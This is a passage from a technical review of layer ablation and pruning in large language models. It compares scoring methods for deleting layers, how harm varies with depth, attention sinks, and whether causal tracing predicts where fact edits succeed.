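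### Choosing layers by accuracy

Hinostroza and colleagues then used accuracy to choose layers. They deleted a quarter of LLaMA-3-8B without retraining it, rescoring after each deletion. In one experiment, they made a separate smaller model for each of eight tests, using that test's training questions for calibration. In the other, they made a single model using a mixture of training questions from all eight. The intact model's average accuracy was 70.0%.

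| Score | Separate model for each test | One model for all tests |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation (accuracy) | 67.5% | 65.0% |
| Cosine score | 59.5% | 60.1% |
| Ablation (perplexity) | 54.9% | 47.1% |
| Gradient times weight | 52.4% | 56.1% |

Accuracy was by far the best guide. Two of the separate models did slightly better than the intact model on their own tests. This is strong evidence for using accuracy when the engineer knows what the model will be used for.

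The accuracy score's advantage depends on having suitable calibration questions. When Hinostroza and colleagues calibrated it on C4, a collection of web text, average accuracy on the eight tests fell to 50.2%. The cosine score gave about 60% whatever the calibration data. Calibrating the accuracy score on easy science questions alone gave 63.2%, so the calibration questions do not have to come from every test.

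The cosine score's second place is surprising, given how poorly it predicted the effect of removing single layers. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *BUDDY*, also found that it did better than perplexity on Llama-3-8B. When they removed eight layers, average accuracy was 60.2% with the cosine score and 57.6% with perplexity, and the cosine score also did better when they removed 4, 12 or 16. But Lu and colleagues found that perplexity did better in two of the four models, including the closely related Llama-3.1-8B.

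One possible explanation is that pruning removes several layers at once. If all of them turn the vector only slightly, the later layers may still receive an input close to the usual one. Perplexity measured after removing a single layer is a poor guide to how the effects of several removals combine. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Hinostroza and colleagues recalculated perplexity after each deletion. Their single-layer correlations also come from other models, so the cosine score may work better in Llama.

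Retraining erased most of these differences when the researchers deleted few layers. They retrained the smaller models with LoRA and rescaled accuracy so that guessing scores 0% and perfect performance scores 100%:

| Share of layers deleted | Chosen by accuracy | Chosen by cosine score |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 60.5% | 59.6% |
| 50% | 42.2% | 31.2% |
| 75% | 12.2% | 9.3% |

With 25% of the layers deleted, even random choices were competitive on average. The choice of layers mattered again at 50%, where random choices reached only 20.5%. The researchers used the test questions to decide when to stop training, which probably made all the figures somewhat too high.

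Lu and colleagues found that removing randomly chosen layers did badly in three of four models, even after retraining. They retrained for two epochs (passes through the training data), while Hinostroza and colleagues trained for up to ten and kept the best result. Results from random choices also vary a lot, and a choice that includes an indispensable early layer can ruin a model. Hinostroza and colleagues averaged over five random choices.

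Choosing layers by accuracy to delete a quarter of LLaMA-3-8B took 4.6 hours on average. Perplexity took about as long, while the cosine score took only nine minutes. Gradient times weight took the longest, at 10.4 hours. This is odd because gradient scores normally take much less computation than ablation. The extra time must come from how the researchers ran the method.

### Is there a single ranking to find?

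Several results suggest that a model's layers have no single correct order of importance, which may explain why no score is consistently best in these comparisons.

*Layer as Puzzle Pieces* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) compared the scores that different pruning methods gave to the layers of LLaMA-2-7B. The methods agreed only in rating a few layers near the beginning or end as highly important. Only some of the scores varied steadily with depth. The methods also harmed different abilities. Using the cosine score to delete 10% of the parameters preserved performance on MMLU and a test of pronoun resolution, but clearly reduced it on other tests. No method was best on every test and at every size.

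Wang and colleagues conclude that every layer contributes something, so they merge neighbouring layers, keeping the most important parts of each, instead of deleting whole layers. After removing 30% of LLaMA-2-7B's parameters without retraining, they measured an average accuracy of 48.2%, compared with 46.1% without the merging step. The modest gain supports the idea that some of the deleted layers were useful.

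The ranking can change from one text to another even with the same scoring method. Zhou and colleagues ranked the layers of Llama-2-7B by the rise in perplexity, separately for different passages of Wikipedia. Layer 10 was about 15th from the bottom on average, but ranged from the very bottom to 26th. The order also changed as they lengthened the text from 256 to 512 tokens. Some of this variation is probably noise, because the loss on one short passage depends on a few hundred predictions, and many middle layers have similar scores. An average ranking over many passages can still be stable.

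Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Redundancy in Large Language Models*, asked whether the measure or the search method matters more when choosing which layers to delete. They removed seven or nine layers from Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, choosing them either to minimise perplexity on web text or to maximise the difference in log-probability between right and wrong answers to common-sense questions. For each objective, they tried seven search methods, from ranking the layers once to evolutionary search.

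Minimising perplexity mostly removed two groups of neighbouring layers, one in the middle of the model and one later, and the search methods largely agreed on which layers to remove. With the question-based aim, the removed layers were scattered through the model, and the search methods agreed less.

The researchers conclude that whether a layer is redundant depends on the purpose. The results support this, but the calibration texts also differed between the two aims. Measuring perplexity on the common-sense questions would show how much of the difference in results comes from the text.

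They also ranked the seven models chosen by perplexity in each setting, once by perplexity and once by accuracy. A positive correlation between the two rankings would mean that lower perplexity went with higher accuracy. Five of the six correlations were negative, and the lowest was −0.78. This is only weak evidence that lower perplexity goes with worse accuracy, because each correlation covers just seven models, some search methods chose the same layers, and two unrelated rankings of seven typically have a correlation about 0.4 away from zero. But there is no sign that small improvements in perplexity lead to better accuracy.

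Improving the question-based measure also did not guarantee better test accuracy. Removing the seven layers the search chose from Llama-3-8B improved the measure on the calibration questions from 0.571 to 0.887, but average accuracy on six tests fell from 74.6% to 60.1%. The removal widened the average gap between right and wrong answers without making the model choose the right answer more often on the tests.

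Kim, Yun and colleagues say that changing the search method typically changed accuracy by one to three percentage points, but the gap between the best and worst methods ranged from 2.0 points in Llama-3-8B to 7.5 in Qwen3-8B. More elaborate searches did not always help. With seven layers removed from Llama-3.1-8B, ranking the layers once by ablation gave 62.5% accuracy, and no other method did better.

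The gate-based optimisation developed by Jansen and colleagues, one of the seven methods, uses second-order estimates of the damage. When choosing seven layers to remove while keeping perplexity low, it did about as well as a single ablation ranking in Llama-3-8B (average perplexity 19.6 against 19.4) but much worse in Qwen3-8B (53.4 against 25.4). Allowing for interactions between layers therefore does not guarantee a better choice, and an estimate that works in one model can fail in another.

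### Did gradients really do worse than chance?

The strongest published claim against gradient-based scores comes from *PALS* (Jamshidi and Shvets, 2026). They deleted half the weights of LLaMA-2-7B but kept all its layers. Within each layer, they chose which weights to delete using Wanda, which scores each weight by its size times the typical size of the activation it acts on. They used layer scores only to decide how much to delete from each layer, between 45% and 55% of its weights.

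| How the share for each layer was set | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 47.3 |
| Gradient times weight, absolute | 38.6 |
| Random | 24.4 |
| Same share for every layer | 12.9 |
| Size of the largest activations | 11.0 |

The gradient-based scores did much worse than random shares. Jamshidi and Shvets offer two explanations, which they call speculative. One is that gradients describe only tiny changes. The other is that a layer may have small gradients because training has already brought its weights close to their best values, not because it is unimportant.

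There are several reasons to doubt the result. The first three rows are single runs on one model, and another table in the same paper gives 45.2 for the gradient norm. More seriously, the published formula for a layer's share is

$$\text{share deleted} = 50\% + \alpha \times \text{standardised importance}$$

with limits at 45% and 55%. Since $\alpha$ is positive, this deletes *more* from layers with high scores, although the text describes the opposite. If the researchers ran the gradient versions with the formula as printed, they cut most deeply into the layers with the largest gradients. The poor results would then suggest that those layers are important, which would be evidence in favour of the gradient scores.

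The baselines are also unusually poor. Wanda's own paper, *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (2023), reports much lower perplexities for the same model with half its weights deleted, also measured on Wikipedia text:

| Method | *PALS* | Wanda's paper |
|---|---|---|
| No weights deleted | 5.33 | 5.12 |
| Wanda, same share for every layer | 12.92 | 6.42 |
| SparseGPT, a second-order method | 13.45 | 6.51 |
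| Delete the smallest weights | 43.05 | 14.89 |

The intact models perform almost equally well, so the discrepancy comes from the pruning. Even the best result in *PALS*, 10.96, is far worse than the result originally reported for ordinary Wanda.

A difference in how the two groups compare weights probably does not explain the baseline's doubled perplexity. Wanda ranks each weight only against others that feed the same output, while *PALS* describes ranking all the weights in a layer together. In the Wanda paper's tests on the older LLaMA-7B, ranking weights across a wider group raised perplexity only from 7.26 to 7.95. The cause of the doubling is still unknown, and it could also distort the comparison between scores.

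Even if the result held up, it would concern how many weights to delete from each layer, not which whole layers to remove. Some gradient scores have done better at choosing layers, as in *GradMAP* and *CascadeFormer*. *GradPruner* also appears to succeed, according to Papernotes' summary. It collects gradients during the first 1% of fine-tuning, uses them to choose which layers to delete, and merges parts of those layers into the ones that remain. It removes 40% of the parameters with a 0.99% loss in accuracy, although the merging and fine-tuning may account for much of that result.

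## Where along the depth of a model does removal do the most harm?

Removing one of the first few layers usually does the most harm. Most models can lose a single middle layer with little damage. The harm from removing late layers depends heavily on the task and on how researchers score the answers. Ablation experiments on standard transformers agree fairly well on this overall pattern, although the scores often disagree about single layers.

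### The first layers

Zhang and colleagues (2024) removed single attention and MLP sublayers from three models and measured accuracy on six question-answering tests. They call the few sublayers with Shapley values far above the rest *cornerstone layers*.

| Model | Cornerstones | Average fall without one cornerstone | Average fall without one other sublayer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Attention 0, MLP 0, MLP 1 | 29.3 points | 1.6 points |
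| Llama-3-70B | Attention 0, MLP 0, MLP 3 | 36.7 points | 0.9 points |
| Mixtral-8x7B | Attention 0, experts 0, experts 1 | 23.5 points | 1.3 points |

Removing one cornerstone sublayer typically reduced the Llama models' accuracy to chance. The top three sublayers accounted for 29% of the total Shapley value in Llama-3-8B and 37% in Llama-3-70B. If all sublayers mattered equally, three would account for 4.7% and 1.9%, so the larger model depends more disproportionately on its cornerstones.

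Mixtral is a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its layers has eight MLPs, called experts, and a router that sends each token to only a few of them. With a cornerstone layer removed, Mixtral still scored above chance on five of the six tests. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this routing keeps the model from relying too much on any one layer, but one model is weak evidence for this.

The earliest layers were also indispensable in newer experiments. *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* (Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) found that Qwen2.5-7B could no longer write coherent text when its layer 1 was removed, and neither could Llama-3.1-8B when either of its first two layers was removed. Most of this damage came from losing the MLP. Layer 0 also dominated the ablation scores of the transformers Abbes and colleagues tested.

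Removing MLPs also seems to do more harm than removing attention in the rest of the model. In an experiment cited by *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026), removing eight MLPs from Mistral lowered its average accuracy from 70.3% to 53.4%, while removing eight attention sublayers lowered it only to 69.7%. Llama's accuracy fell from 68.2% to 61.9% without eight MLPs and to 68.1% without eight attention sublayers.

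Harm peaks early partly because a token's embedding is the same in every text. "Bank" enters layer 0 as the same vector whether the text is about rivers or money, and without layer 0, all the later layers have to work from these bare embeddings. Zhang and colleagues similarly propose that cornerstone layers turn the embeddings into a form on which all the other layers depend.

This does not explain why MLP 3 is a cornerstone in Llama-3-70B but MLPs 1 and 2 are not. An early layer may also be indispensable because it writes one very large value into the residual stream.

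### Massive activations and attention sinks

In most large language models, a few entries of the residual stream grow to hundreds or thousands of times the usual size, mainly at the first token of the text. These *massive activations* usually occur with *attention sinks*, tokens that receive a large share of the attention from many heads even though they carry little information.

A sink is useful because a head's attention weights must add up to 1. When nothing in a text is relevant to a head, it can put its weight on the first token, where it does little harm. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes massive activations as implicit biases on attention, and notes that they do not form in models with explicit parameters for those biases.

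Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced where massive activations begin and end. One or two early MLPs write the huge values. The values then stay in the stream, because the middle layers add only small amounts to the same entries, until a few late sublayers add nearly the exact negative. Numbered from 0, the layers responsible are:

| Model | Layers in total | Layers that write the values | Layers that cancel them |
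|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 32 | 1 | 30 |
| Llama-2-13B | 40 | 3 | 38, 39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 3, 4 | 26, 27 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 6 | 34, 35 |
| Qwen3-14B | 40 | 6 | 39 |

Removing the layer that writes the massive activations should affect attention in all the layers above it. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) tested this in Llama-3-8B by deleting the output of layer 0's MLP at the first token only. Both the massive activations and the attention sinks disappeared. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that the sinks in Qwen3-4B appear in the layer immediately after the one that creates the massive activation.

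Trained models depend on their attention sinks, here the first few tokens. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes how perplexity rises by orders of magnitude when a model keeps only the most recent tokens to save memory and the first few drop out. Keeping four of those first tokens returns perplexity to its earlier level.

Massive activations may therefore explain some of the early peaks. In Qwen3-8B, layer 6 writes the huge values, and *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the three layers whose removal most reduces accuracy on school mathematics problems. Layer 35, which cancels the huge values, is also among the three, but this is probably a coincidence. It is the last layer, so no later layer reads the first token's vector, and failing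 to cancel the values there cannot affect the predictions at other tokens.

The explanation does not fit every model. In Qwen2.5-7B, layers 3 and 4 produce the huge values, but Nepal and colleagues found that layer 1 was the essential early layer.

The early peak may also depend on the design of current models. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) compares a standard model, in which the sixth layer's MLP produces massive activations, with one that has a gate on its attention output. The gate lets a head add nothing to the residual stream, so the head no longer needs a sink. The gated model had no noticeable sinks, and its largest activations grew gradually with depth. Sun and colleagues found that suppressing either massive activations or sinks did not make models worse at predicting text. If sinks cause part of the early peak, gated models should have a lower peak. Removing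 their layers one at a time could test this.

### Middle layers tolerate reordering better than deletion

Calvo González, Paliotta and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging the true depth of LLMs*, altered stretches of consecutive layers in Llama-2-7B without retraining it:

| Change | Layers affected | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 6.2 |
| Put in random order | 15 to 25 | 9.1 |
| All run in parallel | 17 to 27 | 9.3 |
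| Neighbouring pairs run in parallel | 4 to 29 | 9.1 |

Running two layers in parallel means giving both the same input and adding up their outputs. The usual computation and the parallel one are

$$h + f_k(h) + f_{k+1}\big(h + f_k(h)\big) \qquad\text{and}\qquad h + f_k(h) + f_{k+1}(h)$$

Running two neighbouring layers in parallel differs from running them in sequence only in that layer $k+1$ cannot use layer $k$'s output. The results suggest that middle layers make limited use of their immediate predecessors' output. A model's *effective depth* is the shortest depth at which it still works well. With neighbouring pairs in parallel, Llama-2-7B takes 19 steps instead of 32. A practical version of the method generated text about 1.2 times as fast and kept 95–99% of the original accuracy.

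The order of the layers still matters to some extent, since a perplexity of 9.1 instead of 6.2 means 0.38 more loss. Deleting stretches of layers did more damage than running them in parallel, and only a few layers could be deleted before performance fell significantly. Deletion removes both $f_k(h)$ and its influence on the next layer. Each middle layer therefore seems to contribute something useful, even if it hardly matters when.

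*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) reports that most layers make similar, gradual changes to the residual stream, and that the part of the loss due to limited depth is roughly inversely proportional to the number of layers. If many layers each make a small part of the overall change, removing any one of them should do little harm, but removing many should do a lot.

### Training a model without some of its MLPs

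Ikeda, Yano and colleagues (2025), in *Layerwise Importance Analysis of Feed-Forward Networks in Transformer-based Language Models*, got a very different picture by training models from scratch with MLPs in only some layers. They enlarged the remaining MLPs to keep the total number of parameters the same. In a 40-layer model with 1.2 billion parameters, they put MLPs in 28 consecutive layers and compared the results with a standard model:

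| Position of the 28 layers with MLPs | Average relative improvement |
|---|---|
| Middle | +1.29% |
| Start | +0.69% |
| End | +0.52% |

The best of these models performs slightly better than the standard design, even though its first six layers have no MLP. But removing the MLP from layer 0 of a Llama-3 model after training reduces its accuracy to chance.

The advantage of the middle position is small, and chance differences between training runs could account for some of it. But in three smaller models, the same arrangement, with MLPs in the middle 70% of layers, ranked first, second and third among the arrangements tested. Putting all the MLPs in 10–30% of the layers usually made models worse.

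Ikeda and colleagues also estimated the importance of each layer's MLP by dividing each arrangement's performance loss equally among the layers that had no MLP. The most important MLPs were in the middle, from the fifth to the 28th layer in the smaller 40-layer model, while those in the first and last layers were less important than average. This method cannot distinguish between layers that always lost their MLPs together, so the regions are more reliable than their exact boundaries.

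The two kinds of experiment answer different questions. Let $\theta^*$ be the weights of the fully trained standard model. Ablation measures the loss without component $k$ when all the other weights stay as they are. Training without the component lets them adapt:

$$\min_\theta L(\theta,\ \text{without } k) \;\le\; L(\theta^*,\ \text{without } k)$$

The inequality holds because a model trained without a component could always use the same weights that remain after ablation. If training finds the best weights, that model does at least as well as the ablated one, and it may do much better. For example, another MLP could learn to prepare the embeddings or to write the massive activation. Ablation therefore shows what a trained model relies on, which can be far more than a model of that design needs.

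*Reducing Transformer Depth on Demand with Structured Dropout* (2019) skips random layers during training, which makes removing layers later less harmful. In models trained this way, deleting every other layer worked about as well as more elaborate ways of choosing which layers to remove.

### Do models need their late layers?

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, made an influential case that models need surprisingly few of their late layers. To delete $n$ layers, they looked for a block of $n$ consecutive layers that turned the last token's vector least. They measured this by the angle between the vector entering the block and the one leaving it:

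$$d = \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos(\text{cosine similarity})$$

The smallest angles were mostly in the later part of the model, but blocks that included the final layer had some of the largest. After deleting a block, the researchers briefly retrained the model on web text.

Accuracy on MMLU stayed almost constant as more layers were removed, then suddenly fell to chance. The fall came after about 45–55% of the layers were removed in Llama-2 models, 35% in Mistral-7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in Qwen models. After retraining, loss on web text rose slowly and steadily, with no jump where MMLU accuracy collapsed. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell as soon as any layers were missing.

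Gromov and colleagues suggest either that early layers store knowledge while deeper ones are important for reasoning, or that training makes poor use of the deeper layers. Their experiment does not establish where knowledge is stored, because they removed only one region at a time and let the remaining layers adapt.

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, examined what the late layers do, mainly in the 80-layer Llama-3.1-70B. They skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the output of each later layer $l$ changed:

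$$\frac{\lVert f_l(h_{l-1}) - f_l(h'_{l-1}) \rVert}{\lVert f_l(h_{l-1}) \rVert}$$

Here $h'$ is the stream without the skipped layer. Skipping a layer in the first half changed later outputs a lot, but skipping one in the second half changed them much less. The researchers took the largest change over all tokens and prompts, so skipping a late layer had little effect even on the most affected tokens.

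A follow-up experiment skipped layers only at earlier tokens and measured the effect on later ones. Skipping layers in the second half of the model had hardly any effect, apart from a few near the top. Late layers apparently do little to prepare information that later tokens will use.

For predicting the next token, however, the late layers were about as important as the early ones. The paper's abstract says that skipping late layers has a much smaller effect on predictions, but this seems to be true only for later tokens. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half of the model mostly adjusts the probabilities of the next token, with each layer working largely independently of the others.

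They also looked for signs that models use more of their depth on harder problems and found none, either on math problems of increasing difficulty or on questions that need several facts. These tests used 20 examples per level, and most of the layer-skipping results come from ten GSM8K problems, so the experiments could have missed small differences.

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, extended the work to Qwen2.5 models of different sizes and to reasoning models, which write out long solutions before answering. The reasoning models were versions of Qwen2.5 trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. Hu and colleagues define effective depth differently from Calvo González and colleagues, as the point where a model turns from building up information to refining its prediction. They locate this point in three ways:

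- The *cosine measure* finds where layers stop erasing what is in the stream, on average, and start strengthening it.
- The *divergence measure* applies the model's output step to the stream at each depth and finds where the KL divergence from the final prediction falls below half its maximum.
- The *overlap measure* finds where the five most probable tokens at that depth begin to resemble the final five.

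The table gives the results on GSM8K as a share of the model's layers:

| Qwen2.5 size | Cosine, ordinary model | Cosine, reasoning model | Divergence, ordinary model | Overlap, ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| 7B | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| 14B | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| 32B | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

The share of depth that models use is fairly stable across sizes, and it is no higher in the reasoning models. Their better answers probably come from writing more tokens, each of which passes through all the layers. Effective depth was also similar on common-sense questions and competition mathematics.

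The result depends more on the choice of measure than on the size of the model. The cosine measure puts about a quarter to a third of the ordinary models' layers after the turning point. The overlap measure shows the prediction in the three larger models taking shape only in the last 4–5% of the layers.

Layers beyond the turning point can still be essential. The cosine measure puts the 7B reasoning model's turning point at layer 16, but Nepal and colleagues found that removing layer 23 severely damaged the model's performance on GSM8K. A small adjustment that a layer makes to the next-token probabilities can decide whether the answer is right.

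How a model was trained also affects how much it needs its late layers. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) studies models that start out shallow and gain layers during training. Skipping late layers reduced accuracy substantially more in these models than in models trained at full depth from the start. The limited role of late layers in ordinary models is therefore not inevitable in deep transformers.

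### Choosing an answer and writing one

Song and colleagues show that the same test can give opposite impressions of how much the late layers matter, depending on how it is scored. They removed single layers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and scored MMLU in two main ways. Likelihood scoring takes the option to which the model gives the highest probability as its answer. In free generation, the model generates its answer token by token.

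Only the earliest layers seemed to matter much under likelihood scoring, but removing middle and late layers also lowered scores substantially when the model generated text freely. The researchers conclude that likelihood scoring underestimates how much removing layers harms a model.

One reason is that likelihood scoring compares only a few options, so the right answer can become less probable and still score highest. When the model writes freely, it chooses from the whole vocabulary at every step, and mistakes accumulate. If a missing layer causes a fatal error in 1% of tokens, a 200-token solution has a $0.99^{200}$, or about 13%, chance of avoiding one.

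This fits the view of Csordás and colleagues that late layers refine the next-token probabilities. The refinement may hardly affect a choice between four options, but a model writing a long solution needs it hundreds of times. Free generation can also exaggerate the loss of knowledge or reasoning, because a model may fail by rambling or giving its answer in the wrong format.

The task matters as well, as Hinostroza and colleagues also found. Song and colleagues report these results for Llama-3.1-8B with likelihood scoring:

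| Task | Largest fall in accuracy | Where removal does harm |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up a value in a list of pairs | 80 points | First few layers |
| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 30 points | Early layers |
| Multiple-choice mathematics (MathQA) | 6 points | Early and middle layers |

The pattern for looking up values was more complicated in the older LLaMA-7B. Removing either of the first two layers reduced accuracy by up to 60 points, but layers 8 and 10 also mattered. Removing a single attention head in layer 8 reduced accuracy by up to five points, so part of this ability depended on particular heads.

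Song and colleagues also conclude that retrieval and knowledge depend on shallow layers while reasoning depends on deep ones. Differences in scoring could explain part of this contrast, since they used likelihood for the retrieval and common-sense tests and free generation for GSM8K. Their results on Llama-3.1-8B also fit the conclusion poorly, because removing early and middle layers did the most harm when that model wrote out its reasoning on GSM8K.

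### Layers that mathematics depends on

Nepal and colleagues found that performance on mathematics problems can depend on one or two layers well beyond the start of the model. They removed each layer of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B in turn and had the models write solutions to problems from GSM8K and the harder MATH500. Accuracy fell by 60–80% when they removed layer 23 of 28 in Qwen, or either layer 15 or layer 18 of 32 in Llama. On TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, the largest falls were only 10–30%.

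Answer length may explain part of this difference, because a worked solution has many more tokens than a trivia answer, which gives errors more chances to accumulate. But accumulating errors alone would not make layer 23 so much more important than most of its neighbours.

The mistakes suggest that some of these layers matter for arithmetic in particular. In one problem, Joy reads eight pages in 20 minutes, and the model has to work out how long 120 pages will take. Without layer 23, Qwen wrote a fluent solution with the right steps and correctly found that Joy reads 0.4 pages per minute. It then calculated 120/0.4 as 2,400 instead of 300. Without layer 15, Llama calculated 20/8 as 4. Two examples are too few to tell whether most of the failures were of this kind.

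The critical layers differ in which sublayers matter. In Qwen's layer 23 and Llama's layer 15, removing either attention or the MLP did harm. In Llama's layer 18, removing the MLP did nearly as much harm as removing the whole layer, while removing attention did very little.

The same layers were critical in four versions of each model: the base model, one trained to follow instructions, one trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, and one trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Because the base model already depends on these layers, Nepal and colleagues conclude that the pattern forms in pre-training, the initial training on large amounts of text, and that later training mostly preserves it. This is good evidence for these two models, which both have 7 to 8 billion parameters.

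Song and colleagues say that distillation, or training on another model's solutions, redistributes reasoning across the layers. In their experiments, the distilled Llama was more accurate and slightly less sensitive to losing deep layers, but it was still vulnerable to losing early and middle ones.

Replacing a single attention output matrix in the distilled model with the base model's version reduced accuracy by at most about six points. Distillation may therefore have improved the model through modest changes in many layers, without changing which layers it depends on most.

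### Mixtures of experts and mixed designs

Most of these maps describe dense transformers, in which every token passes through all the weights. Many of the largest models now use mixtures of experts, and *Depth-Aware Sensitivity Analysis of Mixture-of-Experts Models via Magnitude-Based Expert Masking* (2026) notes that little work has examined how layer sensitivity varies with depth in these models.

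One small mixture-of-experts model, the 16-layer OLMoE, shows a different pattern from the dense models. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) reports what happened when researchers removed the experts that the router had weighted most heavily for each token. The table gives the average rise in loss at the six layers tested:

| Experts removed | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 7 | Layer 8 | Layer 9 | Layer 15 |
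|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.018 | 0.009 | 0.015 | 0.029 | 0.082 |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.035 | 0.010 | 0.045 | 0.061 | 0.214 |

The last layer was the most sensitive and the first was among the least sensitive. However, the experiment left each layer's attention and some of its experts in place, so it does not show that OLMoE could do without all of layer 0.

The harm in the last layer, layer 15, was also concentrated on a few tokens. With seven experts removed, the median rise in loss stayed below 0.02 at every layer tested, but in layer 15 the loss on the worst-affected 5% of tokens rose by at least 2.6. An average ablation score can therefore be high even if the removed part matters for only a few tokens.

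Models that combine attention with recurrent state-space components have their own pattern. Borobia and colleagues divided the small model Falcon-H1-0.5B into thirds and removed all the components of one type from one third at a time. Removing the state-space components from the early third reduced accuracy from 56.8% to 25.5% on MMLU, about the level of guessing, and from 40% to 2% on the mathematics test GSM8K. Removing them from the late third reduced MMLU accuracy only to 53.8%. Removing attention from the middle third reduced GSM8K accuracy to zero.

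Some of the newest large models differ even more from the ones in these experiments. Kimi K3, released in 2026, has 93 layers, of which 69 use a form of attention with a fixed-size recurrent state and 24 use attention over the whole text. Its gated attention reduces the need for attention sinks. It also replaces the usual running sum of layer outputs with attention residuals, which let later layers draw on early outputs directly. Removing layers from it may therefore not produce the pattern found in Llama and Qwen, where harm peaks in the early layers and the middle layers tolerate removal.

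## Does a high score show that a capability is stored in that layer?

A high ablation score shows that a trained model needs a layer, but not what the layer does. For example, Nepal and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B fails at most mathematics problems without layer 23. That layer might hold rules of arithmetic, or it might only put numbers into a form that later layers can use.

Suppose removing each of three layers lowers accuracy on three tasks by these invented amounts:

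| Layer removed | Its role | Geography | Arithmetic | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Prepares the embeddings | 60 points | 60 points | 60 points |
| 12 | Recalls places | 50 points | 2 points | 1 point |
| 20 | Calculates | 1 point | 45 points | 2 points |

Layer 0 has the highest score for geography but stores no geographical knowledge. Every task needs it. The cornerstone layers that Zhang and colleagues identified may also be needed for every task without storing any particular capability.

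A low score is also ambiguous. If removing a layer does no harm, Gromov and colleagues infer that its weights are not necessary for storing the knowledge, but those weights may still hold a redundant copy of it.

### What would support a claim of location

The table gives better evidence about layers 12 and 20. Removing layer 12 harms performance on geography but not on arithmetic, while removing layer 20 does the reverse. Neuropsychologists call this a double dissociation. *Vocabulary and the Brain* (2016) gives the example that some people with brain damage can speak but not sing, while others can sing but not speak.

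Removing a layer may hurt arithmetic more than geography simply because arithmetic is more fragile, for example if it takes longer answers. Finding another layer whose removal hurts geography more than arithmetic would help rule this out. The two results together are called a double dissociation. When Hinostroza and colleagues removed layer 14 of OLMo, mathematics suffered far more than programming, but that is only half of a double dissociation.

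*What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) comes closer to locating capabilities in particular layers, in a model that also reads images. It places vision mainly in the early and middle layers and reasoning in the late ones. But it located reasoning by skipping layers and apparently located vision by changing the input, so the two results are not directly comparable.

Capabilities may be separated partly by type of sublayer rather than by depth. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026), damaging MLPs produced vague or formulaic text that drifted from the prompt, while damaging attention produced a different mix of errors. *Who Reasons in the Large Language Models?* (2025) argues that the attention sublayer's output matrix is central to reasoning, although some of its evidence is qualitative.

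Even a double dissociation would not prove that layer 12 stores the ability, because the layer might only carry the name of a country from one token to another. A further test is to copy the layer into a model that lacks the ability and see whether that model gains it.

### Tracing a fact and editing it

Facts are convenient for testing claims about storage because researchers can change them in a model one at a time. If a layer holds the fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle, changing that layer should be the best way to make the model name another city. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this assumption on 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters.

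They located each fact by a method called causal tracing:

1. Run the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and save the outputs of its MLPs.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the embeddings of "Space Needle". In this example, the probability of "Seattle" falls from 0.923 to 0.001.
3. Copy the saved outputs of five neighbouring MLPs at one token into the noisy run, and measure how much of the lost probability returns.

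If the probability rises to 0.462, half of the loss has returned, and the tracing effect is 0.5. This is a test of sufficiency.

Hase and colleagues edited models mainly with ROME, which changes the last matrix of one MLP so that the model gives a chosen false answer. They scored each edit by how much it raised the false answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible rise.

If tracing shows where to edit, editing a given layer should work best for the facts that have large tracing effects there. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME in this model, the correlation was slightly negative, at −0.13. At most layers it was close to zero. The researchers also tried to predict edit success statistically:

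| Information used | Variance in edit success explained |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Which layer they edited | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

These percentages are less striking than they look. ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, so most of the variance probably comes from the last layer's poor results, which left little for tracing to explain. The stronger evidence is that editing worked at almost any layer, including layers where tracing did not find the fact.

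Tests with more varied results support the same conclusion. Hase and colleagues tried other editing methods and other aims, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. On average, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance in editing success, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. They also located facts by setting activations to zero, a form of ablation, and this was no better a guide to editing than tracing.

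Their explanation is that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". An edit at one layer can override what the others contribute. They found this surprising because a transformer usually works badly if its layers are reordered. It is somewhat less surprising now that Calvo González and colleagues have shown that the middle layers of Llama-2-7B tolerate reordering well.

Tracing and editing may answer different questions, as Hase and colleagues largely accept. Tracing shows where the model carries information about a fact as it runs, and editing shows where changing the weights can override that information. Tracing could therefore be right about where the information is without helping to choose where to edit. If so, a successful edit does not confirm where the fact was stored.

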